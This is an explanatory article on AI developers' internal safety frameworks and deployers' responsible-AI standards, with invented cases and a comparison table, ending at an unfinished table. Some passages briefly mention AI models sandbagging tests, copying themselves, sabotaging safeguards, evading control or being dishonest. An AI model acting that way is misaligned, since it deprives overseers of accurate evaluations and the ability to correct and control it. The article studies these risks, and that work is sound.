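# Internal AI safety policies: what they contain and whether they change release decisions

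## What is an internal AI safety policy?

An internal AI safety policy is an organisation's written rules for what it must test before it trains, releases or uses an artificial intelligence system, who must approve that step, and what happens if the results are bad or missing. Developers, which train AI models, write such policies. So do deployers, which use AI systems in their own work or products and usually get them from someone else. The policies are internal because each organisation sets its own rules and its own staff apply them. Many developers still publish theirs, and California law has required the largest ones to do so since January 2026.

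The best-known internal AI safety policies deal with severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes these policies as protocols for keeping the risks of the most advanced models at an acceptable level. They may not achieve this, since a company can publish and follow a strict rule and still release exactly what it would have released without it.

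### Documents that go by the name

Companies put several kinds of document under the heading of AI policy, and most of them cannot hold up a release.

Public principles are the broadest kind of policy. A company's leadership writes them, and they nominally bind everyone who works there. In June 2018 Google published seven objectives for its AI work, among them that AI should "be socially beneficial" and "be built and tested for safety", and listed four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons. Google called these "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products, but they include no test with a pass mark and don't assign anyone to decide whether a product meets them. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted at the time that chief executive Sundar Pichai had not specified how the company would be accountable for following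 the principles. Google revised them in February 2025.

Usage rules, often called acceptable-use policies, are terms that a developer writes and customers must accept to get access to its models. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to maintain rules against using its models to cause severe harm, and kept the option of cutting off access in extreme cases. It also promised to contractually require the firms through which it sells its models to follow the same or similar safety measures. These commitments limit what others do with a model after release and have no bearing on whether the developer should release it.

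A responsible-AI standard covers everyday harms such as unfairness, loss of privacy and unsafe products. Typically, a central office drafts it and product teams must follow it. It is the main document for most deployers, since they do not train the models they use. Readers can easily confuse it with a policy on severe risks, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published documents, separates the two. The index lists IBM as a company that has summarised its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks.

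A safety framework addresses those severe risks by linking what a model can do to the protections it must have. It describes levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, that trigger further requirements once a model reaches them. Anthropic's 2023 policy covered only catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and left bias, misinformation and customer privacy to other work. The names vary (Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework, Frontier Safety Framework), but *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change these documents, points out that the basic design is the same. Senior leaders adopt the framework, and it binds the developer's own researchers and product teams. At Anthropic, the board of directors must approve changes, after consultation with a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

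A launch-review procedure applies the framework to a decision about a particular model. Some developers write this procedure into the framework itself. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI (2023) adopted, a Preparedness team runs the tests, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision. The advisory group has no veto, and the leadership may decide without it. Google DeepMind words the approval step more strictly. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company allows a model that has reached a threshold to be released publicly, or used at large scale by its own staff, only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe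 enough for a stated use. A release gate is a point like this one, where a model may go no further until someone has approved it against stated conditions.

### Safety over speed

"Safety over speed" means that if the launch date arrives before the safety evidence is ready, the organisation waits by default. The people who want to launch then have to show that the model meets the standard. If the default were to launch, anyone who wanted to hold the model back would have to prove that it is dangerous without the evidence that the unfinished tests were supposed to provide.

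In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause the training of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it could build them before it could comply with the matching safety procedures. It also promised to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause. This matters because a firm that would run out of money during a pause is unlikely to pause. OpenAI's 2023 framework scored models from "low" to "critical" risk and allowed the release only of those that scored "medium" or below once safeguards, the measures that lower risk, were in place. By December 2025, according to METR, nine of the twelve published frameworks contained conditions for halting a release.

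The rule was never absolute, since Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were racing towards catastrophe. Ambiguous evidence can also make a default rule hard to apply. In a review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high, and by the time longer laboratory studies were finished, more powerful models were available. Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards from May 2025 without proof that they were needed.

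An invented case shows how much a policy's wording matters. A company plans to release a new assistant on 1 October. Three outside biologists are to spend sixty hours trying to get the model to help make a dangerous pathogen. By 30 September they have done forty. In one session the model gave advice that one biologist thinks would help a beginner. Another thinks the advice is in any textbook, and the third has not looked at it yet. A rival has announced a launch for the following week.

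Suppose the company's policy reads: "We take safety seriously and test our models rigorously before release." Forty hours of expert testing is rigorous by some standards, so the head of product can launch on 1 October and truthfully say that the company followed its policy. That would also be true if the company waited, so the policy plays no part in the decision.

Now suppose the policy requires the full sixty hours of testing, and fails the model if two of the three biologists judge in any session that it gave a beginner real help beyond what textbooks offer. The head of safety, who does not report to the head of product, must sign before any customer gets access, and any exception must go to the board in writing. On 30 September the test is incomplete, and in the disputed session only one biologist has voted to fail the model. Launching the next day would clearly break the rule. The company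 can finish the test and launch late, or it can ask the board for an exception. The board might grant one, but there would be a record of the request and who made it. The precise wording lets people check whether the company followed the rule, but the rule may still be a bad one. Sixty hours may be far too few, and the biologists may be looking for the wrong thing.

### From principles to law

Google's 2018 AI principles came out of an argument over its contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. The company published them days after confirming that it would not renew the contract. Promises about testing came later, in July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public reporting. Nine more signed over the following year.

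The idea of tying precautions to measured abilities came from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluations team later became METR. On 19 September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it says was the first by a major AI company. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its Preparedness Framework, labelled a beta. In May 2024, sixteen companies from several continents agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. The companies were to set those thresholds themselves, with input from governments and other trusted parties.

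Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least twelve companies with such frameworks in November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. Zhu still found twelve in September 2026. Some signatories published their frameworks late or not at all, and METR's index at one point listed Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among those that had published nothing. Meanwhile, legislators had begun to use the voluntary practice as a model. California passed a law requiring frameworks in September 2025. New York followed in December and Illinois in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts a similar duty on the companies that sign it.

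Companies keep revising these policies. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years, so any claim about what a company's policy required needs a date.

### How a policy can change a release

People usually think of a policy's effect as stopping or delaying a release, which is also the easiest effect to notice. The company withholds the model, temporarily or permanently, because the model has not met a condition.

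A policy can also change the conditions of a release without changing its date. The developer might add filters, restrict access to vetted customers or switch off a feature. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models with stronger protections because, as Bengio and colleagues report, their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. Anthropic says it developed more accurate filters for dangerous content to comply with the stricter standard in its policy.

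The remaining effect comes much earlier, during development. If staff know that a model two generations away will need a certain protection, they may start building it now, so the launch may go ahead on time with no visible conflict. Anthropic calls this an "internal forcing function". The most detailed account comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR devise scaling policies in 2023 and has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that without something very similar to the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant as they are to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) in the areas the policy singled out.

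Karnofsky's explanation is mostly organizational. He says researchers prioritized the filters largely because of pressure from the policy. Engineers then had to fit the filters into the company's products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and outside partners had to run the same filters on their own platforms. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views on what was dangerous. A written goal, and an officer responsible for it, kept them working on the same thing. Karnofsky has an obvious stake in the policy's reputation, but he also says he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort and calls the policy's effect on the company's information security mixed. These reservations suggest that he is not simply promoting the policy.

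### Why cause is hard to prove

To know whether a policy changed a release, we would have to compare it with the release that would have happened without the policy, which outsiders almost never see. If the company in the invented case launches on 8 October, outsiders may not know that it had planned to launch on the 1st. Even if they do, the company may also have been short of computing power that week, its lawyers may have been nervous, or the product may not have worked. Several of these can be true together, and the company can announce whichever reason is most flattering.

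*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments on thirty yes-or-no indicators, using only what the companies themselves had made public. The average score was 53%. A company could earn a point for continuing an existing practice, and could miss one for work it did but didn't disclose. The scores therefore measure disclosed conduct and don't show whether the commitments changed it.

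Some rules could hardly have changed anything when they were new. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic noted that it had already committed to many of the measures listed for its current models, and that the policy did not alter its existing products. Anthropic's compliance with those rules in late 2023 is therefore no evidence that writing them down had an effect. The evidence has to come from later models, which needed protections Anthropic did not yet have.

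Sociologists say an organisation "decouples" when the formal structure it displays doesn't match the work it does. Zhu considers this as one explanation for why developers announce the weakening of a commitment less often than the strengthening of one. A decoupled policy can look excellent on paper without guiding what the developer does. It is just as easy to overlook the effect of a policy that works. If a policy influenced decisions two years before a launch, and the model then passes its tests and launches on time, an observer who counts only delayed releases will conclude that the policy did nothing.

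The most useful evidence of whether a policy changed a release decision is a record from the time showing a planned date, an objection that cites the rule, and a changed plan. Such records are mostly internal and tend to become public through leaks, lawsuits or voluntary disclosure. Wang and colleagues propose that companies report what they did about each part of a commitment six months after making it, so that readers could judge whether it had changed the companies' conduct. The White House commitments did not require such a report.

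## What must happen before release under a developer's safety framework?

Developers' safety frameworks follow roughly the same sequence. The company chooses which severe risks to watch for and, for each one, describes an ability that would make a model dangerous. Staff test new models for that ability. If a model has it, or might have it, the company adds safeguards and estimates the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Someone with the authority to decide then approves or refuses the release, and the company publishes an account of its tests and reasons, usually in a system card.

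Frameworks differ in how firmly they fix each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the easiest to follow from beginning to end because it names the person or group responsible at almost every step. This second version is dated 15 April 2025, and OpenAI appears not to have published a successor. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a planned revision, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still used the risk categories and danger levels of version 2. In a separate May 2026 document on how its practices fit new laws, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

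### Which risks OpenAI tracks

OpenAI limits the framework to severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Within that limit, a dangerous ability becomes a "tracked category" if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the AI system to the harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm.
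- Severe: there is a believable scenario in which the harm reaches the scale just described.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy could prevent it.

Three categories currently qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

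The criteria exclude some risks that many people would consider serious. OpenAI tracked persuasion until 2025, then decided that it did not meet the criteria and left it to usage rules and guidelines for model behaviour. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "research categories", partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. The same list contains several ways a model might escape control, such as copying itself, sabotaging its safeguards, or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). OpenAI studies these risks and suggests responses. If a model might be sandbagging, evaluators should assume a cautious upper estimate of its true score. But research categories have no threshold at which a release must wait. Because tracked risks must be measurable, a grave danger that nobody yet knows how to test for stays outside the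 main procedure.

### What High and Critical mean

Each tracked category has two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind, with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |
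| Cybersecurity | Automates entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

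At the High level, OpenAI's requirements depend on the category. For biology, OpenAI requires security controls to protect the model from theft, and safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company gets access. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model acting harmfully on its own, which must be in place before OpenAI's own staff use the model on a large scale. For self-improvement, it requires only the security controls.

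At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In all three categories, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Version 2 of the framework contains no such standard, so OpenAI can end a halt by writing one itself, without outside approval. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity while the revision was still under way. It set out the protections it considered necessary in a post, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

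### The tests and the two reports

OpenAI applies the framework to every frontier model it plans to release and to any AI agent, even one used only internally, that substantially extends what AI can do. The framework also covers big changes to an existing model's availability, such as publishing the model's files or letting customers retrain it. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the framework applies in unclear cases.

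Every covered model goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. The biology tests check whether the model can supply sensitive information at five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to releasing it. Staff try to find the most a determined attacker could get out of the model by testing a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available supporting software. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

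OpenAI gives each automated test an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that would suggest the model has reached High or Critical capability. Staff collect the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group then either decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or asks for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. It also considers how sound the tests were and any other evidence it has, so it can decide that a model has not crossed the threshold despite a high score.

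If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the harm could happen, match each with safeguards, describe how well those safeguards work, and assess the remaining risk. For each safeguard, staff must choose how to measure its performance and what level it must reach. The framework suggests methods, such as seeing how much effort expert testers need to get past a refusal, but it doesn't set the level. OpenAI borrowed the idea of two linked reports from Anthropic.

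The Safety Advisory Group then considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend further safeguards or a narrower release. It must keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The group also considers models that other developers have already released. Under certain conditions, OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker protections.

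OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI developers' safety practices, called the updated framework (version 2) clearly better than its predecessor but underspecified, because its sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance. The post concluded that the framework wasn't much of a commitment. A fixed pass mark for a filter could soon become too lax as attackers improve, and different releases of the same model carry different risks, so there is a case for leaving the level open. But OpenAI could have required each team to publish its own pass mark before testing began. Version 2 does not require this, so an outsider cannot tell whether staff chose a demanding standard or one they already knew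 the model would meet.

### Who approves, and what becomes public

Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, as in 2023, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the chief executive or a delegate decides, with or without the group's advice. In version 2, the chief executive or delegate also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who settles any question the group has to decide.

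The board can still reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. This is the only check in the procedure by people the chief executive does not appoint under the framework, and it works only if the board looks into a case.

Employees have a smaller role. They may ask for a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, and may report suspected violations. After a major release, OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked category and its reasons for going ahead. For a model above the High threshold, it also describes the safeguards. The company may shorten or redact any of this to protect safety or its intellectual property.

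Most of version 2 is about release to the public, but in 2026 OpenAI added requirements at earlier stages. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), staff could not use Astra until it passed an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaved as intended. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a period of restricted use after that, before the model became more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's protections into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment.

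One of the new rules for training leaves less room for discretion than anything in version 2. If automated monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI has not yet included these practices in a published framework, but it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it was working on one for training.

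### A biology model goes through OpenAI's steps

Suppose OpenAI has built a model called Heron that is unusually good at biology. The company wants to offer it to everyone through a chat service and keep the model's files private. Below, "(judgement)" marks each point where the written rules don't settle the matter and someone has to decide.

Heron is a frontier model intended for release, so the framework covers it, and biology is a tracked category. Nobody has any discretion over either point. Staff prepare a version of Heron that almost never refuses and run the automated tests. They decided beforehand that a score of 70% on laboratory troubleshooting would point to the High level. The framework calls for an indicative threshold but gives no figure, so the 70% is their own judgement. Heron scores 74%. It does badly on another test, which involves ordering materials online.

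The Safety Advisory Group reads these mixed results in the Capabilities Report. It could declare the High threshold crossed immediately, but it asks for a laboratory study first (judgement). Forty people with basic training attempt a harmless procedure that resembles one step in making a pathogen. Nine of the 20 who use Heron succeed, compared with five of the 20 who have only tools available in 2021. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The definition of High requires "meaningful" help, and the study hasn't established whether Heron gives it.

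The group rates Heron High anyway, as a precaution (judgement), though version 2 does not require it to treat an inconclusive result this way. OpenAI has made the same choice with real models. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, and the company tightened its controls before it had a firm answer. The group must also consider whether Heron reaches the Critical level. Two virologists who spent a month with Heron got useful suggestions from it but nothing resembling a new pathogen, so the group finds that Heron falls short of Critical (judgement).

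The High rating means OpenAI must protect Heron's files with many security controls, including strict access limits, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before release. Staff consider how a terrorist might get help from Heron, for instance by tricking it out of a refusal or by posing as a vaccine researcher. They decide that a filter must stop 95% of attempts by expert testers (judgement). The testers make 500 attempts and the filter stops 480, or 96%.

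Heron has met the target, but 20 attempts got through, and a biologist on the team finds one of the resulting answers alarming. The group does not think the remaining risk is "sufficiently" small, and recommends that OpenAI offer Heron only to research institutions it has vetted for the first three months (judgement).

The chief executive now has this recommendation and a launch planned for the following week. The framework lets the chief executive accept residual risk and gives no standard for when to overrule the group. The chief executive decides to release Heron to everyone on the planned date (judgement). The board's committee could review the decision but chooses not to (judgement). OpenAI publishes its results and reasons, leaving out filter details that might help an attacker (judgement).

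Everyone involved has followed the framework, and would also have followed it if the chief executive had accepted the three-month restriction. If the advisory group had found after the laboratory study that Heron was below the High threshold, OpenAI could have released it with no extra safeguards. OpenAI would have broken the framework's rules if it had skipped the tests, or had rated Heron High and released it without safeguards against misuse.

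### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to work similarly, tying each capability threshold to safeguards that a model needed before release. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. As of July 2026, the latest version Anthropic had listed was 3.3, in effect since 26 May. The policy now separates what Anthropic commits to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic doesn't promise to carry them out alone.

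The new policy centres on a risk report, in which Anthropic estimates the combined risk from all its deployed models and explains why it considers it acceptable to proceed. Anthropic publishes these reports periodically and updates them between editions when an individual model changes the assessment. They also cover models that only staff use, if those models add significant risk.

A risk report avoids some of the difficulty of deciding whether a model has crossed a line. Shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. It therefore published the report on the model's sabotage risk that crossing the threshold would have required.

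The policy still contains thresholds, and their wording can still be unclear. Version 3.0 described AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the overall rate of AI progress or only doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity would be much easier, because progress also depends on computing power. In version 3.1, Anthropic confirmed that it meant the overall rate.

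Alongside the reports, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for its safety work. By April 2026 it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how different data-retention rules could improve its safeguards. The goals are non-binding, so missing one does not delay a model's release.

Under version 2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, made the final decision about a model. Anthropic has since given more oversight powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the separate body that it consults about changes to the policy. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to ask for an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. These powers could make it much harder for Anthropic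 to publish a weak report without anyone noticing, but they do not include a veto over releases.

Pausing is now mostly optional for Anthropic. The company has dropped its general commitment to stop unilaterally if safeguards fall behind, and it promises to delay only if its leaders believe both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Version 3.1 of its policy clarifies that it may also pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

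### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, keeps release more closely tied to a model's abilities. It defines capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels", for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. It also includes an exploratory approach to models that might evade human control. Its coverage of manipulation differs from the approach of OpenAI, which decided five months earlier that persuasion did not belong in its framework.

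Google DeepMind tests its models periodically for signs that they are approaching one of these levels. It sets an alert threshold below each level so that staff have time to prepare a response before the model becomes dangerous. The response has two parts. Security measures make the model harder to steal, and are stricter for more dangerous abilities. Deployment measures, such as filters and monitoring, limit what users can do with the model.

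Google DeepMind's governance body must approve a safety case showing that these measures have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The requirement for approval before large-scale internal use applies to models that could greatly accelerate AI research. This makes sense because such a model could do most of its harm, or most of its work towards a more dangerous successor, without ever reaching a customer. Google DeepMind keeps open the option of halting further development, but no capability level triggers a halt automatically.

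### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta started from specific catastrophes, such as the spread of a biological weapon, and set risk levels by how much a model would contribute to each. A model that gave significant help was High risk, and Meta would not release it until safeguards had brought the risk down to moderate. A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe was Critical, and development had to stop. Because of the word "uniquely", a model would not be Critical if people could get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledged Meta's framework as an influence on its own five criteria, which include the similar idea of a "net new" harm.

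Microsoft and Amazon published shorter frameworks in the same month. Microsoft gave its models a quick test for early signs of danger and a fuller assessment if any appeared. Its executive officers or their delegates decided whether to deploy a model, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not sufficiently reduce a high or critical risk. Amazon promised not to deploy a model that had crossed one of its thresholds until it had appropriate safeguards. Neither company defined sufficient or appropriate safeguards numerically.

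xAI did use numbers. Under its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, a model could answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with biological weapons. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Anyone with the test results could see whether a model had passed, which is impossible with OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize". But a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would have met the limit for dishonesty, and a clear rule of that kind may do less for safety than a vague one in the hands of careful people.

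### The frameworks compared

The table gives the version of each framework described above. For Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, these are the 2025 versions.

| Developer and version | Risks covered | Trigger | Who decides | Internal deployment | Must anyone stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Model reaches High or Critical | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; board may reverse | Yes, for large-scale use at High in cybersecurity and for any Critical model | High: no release without sufficient safeguards. Critical: development halts until OpenAI has specified a standard |
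| Anthropic, version 3.3 (May 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, sabotage by the model | Periodic risk reports, with updates for individual models | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer under version 2; the Trust can request outside review | Yes, in risk reports if the risk is significant | Only in narrow circumstances; otherwise a pause is optional |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, loss of control | Alert threshold, then critical capability level | Internal governance body | Yes, for large-scale use of models that accelerate AI research | No release until the safety case is adequate; a halt to development is optional |
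| Meta (February 2025) | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons | Model contributes to a described catastrophe | Senior leaders | Access restricted at High and Critical | High: no release. Critical: development stops |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Early signs of danger, then a fuller assessment | Executive officers or delegates | Chiefly through security measures | Yes, if it cannot sufficiently reduce a high or critical risk |
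| Amazon (February 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Model reaches a critical capability threshold | Senior leaders | Chiefly through security measures | No deployment without appropriate safeguards |
| xAI (August 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Scores on set benchmarks | Staff responsible for each risk | No separate gate | Models must meet the limits before deployment |

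Six of the seven developers make release conditional on safeguards or test scores, and OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft also describe conditions under which development must stop. In every case, the company's own people decide whether those conditions apply and when they have ended. Anthropic's Trust can bring in outside reviewers, and OpenAI may ask independent experts for an opinion, but no framework lets anyone outside the company block a release.

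## What do organisations that use AI require, and does it change what they do?

An organisation that buys an AI system can refuse to use it, limit what staff do with it, or switch it off later, though it cannot block the developer's release. Such organisations set out their rules for these decisions in a responsible-AI standard, which addresses harms such as hospital software overlooking a sick patient or a screening tool wrongly flagging a traveller.

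### The usual parts of a deployer's standard

Standards differ in detail but tend to have the same seven parts:

- Inventory: a register of the AI systems in use, with the purpose of each and the person responsible for it.
- Sorting by risk: a rule for deciding which systems need close attention.
- Impact assessment: a written account, before launch, of whom the system could affect and how it could fail.
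- Review of sensitive uses: an examination by people outside the project team when a system could affect someone's health, rights or livelihood.
- Named approval: a particular person or committee must agree before launch.
- Monitoring: checks after launch that the system still works and that staff use it as intended.
- Power to switch off: someone has both the authority and the technical means to stop the system.

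The later steps depend on the early ones, because nobody reviews a system that never entered the inventory, and a low risk rating usually exempts a system from most of the other steps. Monitoring matters because some errors are hard to foresee. At Intermountain Health, a US network of 33 hospitals, a summarising tool read a nurse's note about housekeepers preparing a room and reported that the care team had "cleaned the patient". The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) describes the hospital leaders' meeting where Intermountain's chief executive told this story.

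Many organisations base their standards on outside documents. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance that divides the work into four functions: govern (assign responsibilities), map (identify a system's risks), measure (test for them) and manage (reduce them). ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, roles and procedures for AI. Independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. A certificate is evidence that the organisation has and runs such a system, but not that any particular AI product is safe. Neither document sets a level of risk at which an organisation must reject a product.

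### Microsoft's product reviews

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard dates from 2019 and governs the company's own products. It is separate from the framework for severe risks, although the two now share some requirements. When Microsoft published the second version of the Standard in June 2022, it also announced that it would retire facial-analysis features meant to infer a person's emotional state or attributes such as age and gender. New customers lost access to these features at once, and existing customers had a year to stop using them. Microsoft also restricted facial recognition to customers and uses it had approved.

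Microsoft said it was withdrawing the emotion recognition features to bring the service into line with the standard. It also cited privacy concerns and the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are or whether faces reliably show them. This is unusually good evidence that a standard changed a product, because the features were already on sale and Microsoft gave the standard as a reason for withdrawing them. But critics had attacked emotion recognition for years, and Microsoft might have dropped it anyway.

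Microsoft's account of its reviews in the *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives the number carried out, but not how many cases the company refused, delayed or changed. Microsoft reports that its staff handled more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. A use counts as sensitive if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, injure them physically or psychologically, or restrict their human rights. More than 30% of the sensitive cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023 that the company said it had declined to build and deploy certain AI applications.

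The case studies in the 2026 report describe changes to products that Microsoft went on to release. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, must get the user's approval before it sends or modifies anything, unless the user's instructions already gave permission. Microsoft offered it to a limited group in March 2026 and to everyone in June. The company released Copilot Health first to selected American adults because it had done its user research with adults in the United States. For an image generator, staff made the child-safety filters more sensitive and accepted that they would block some harmless pictures. Microsoft chose these examples, and its product teams might have made some of the changes without a review, since few customers want an assistant that sends emails without permission.

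The latest version of Microsoft's standard adds a chapter on AI applications it gets from other companies. Staff must check whether the proposed use is restricted and so cannot proceed, or sensitive and so needs review. They must also record the application in a registry, assess how people might misuse it, and write down the residual risk and their reasons for going ahead. The people who supervise the application need training and a way to override or halt it. Microsoft's examples in this part of the report are its own products, so they don't show how strict it is with other companies' software.

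### US federal agencies and the April 2026 deadline

The US government gave its agencies a deadline to either meet a standard for an AI system or stop using it. The rule is in memorandum M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which also tells agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and adopt AI faster.

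The strict requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before deployment and complete an impact assessment and an independent review. They must also train staff, monitor for harm, provide fail-safes, and give people a way to appeal and comment. Agencies had 365 days from 3 April 2025 to comply, and could keep running their existing systems in the meantime. After that, they had to stop using any system that did not comply, unless their chief AI officer waived a requirement.

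US federal agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, not counting the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. They rated 445 of these as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to GovExec (2026). The government appears not to have published a total for how many met the risk management deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* is the best available record. The news site contacted 28 agencies in April 2026 and compared their answers with their published inventories.

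| Agency | What it did by the deadline or soon after | What remained |
|---|---|---|
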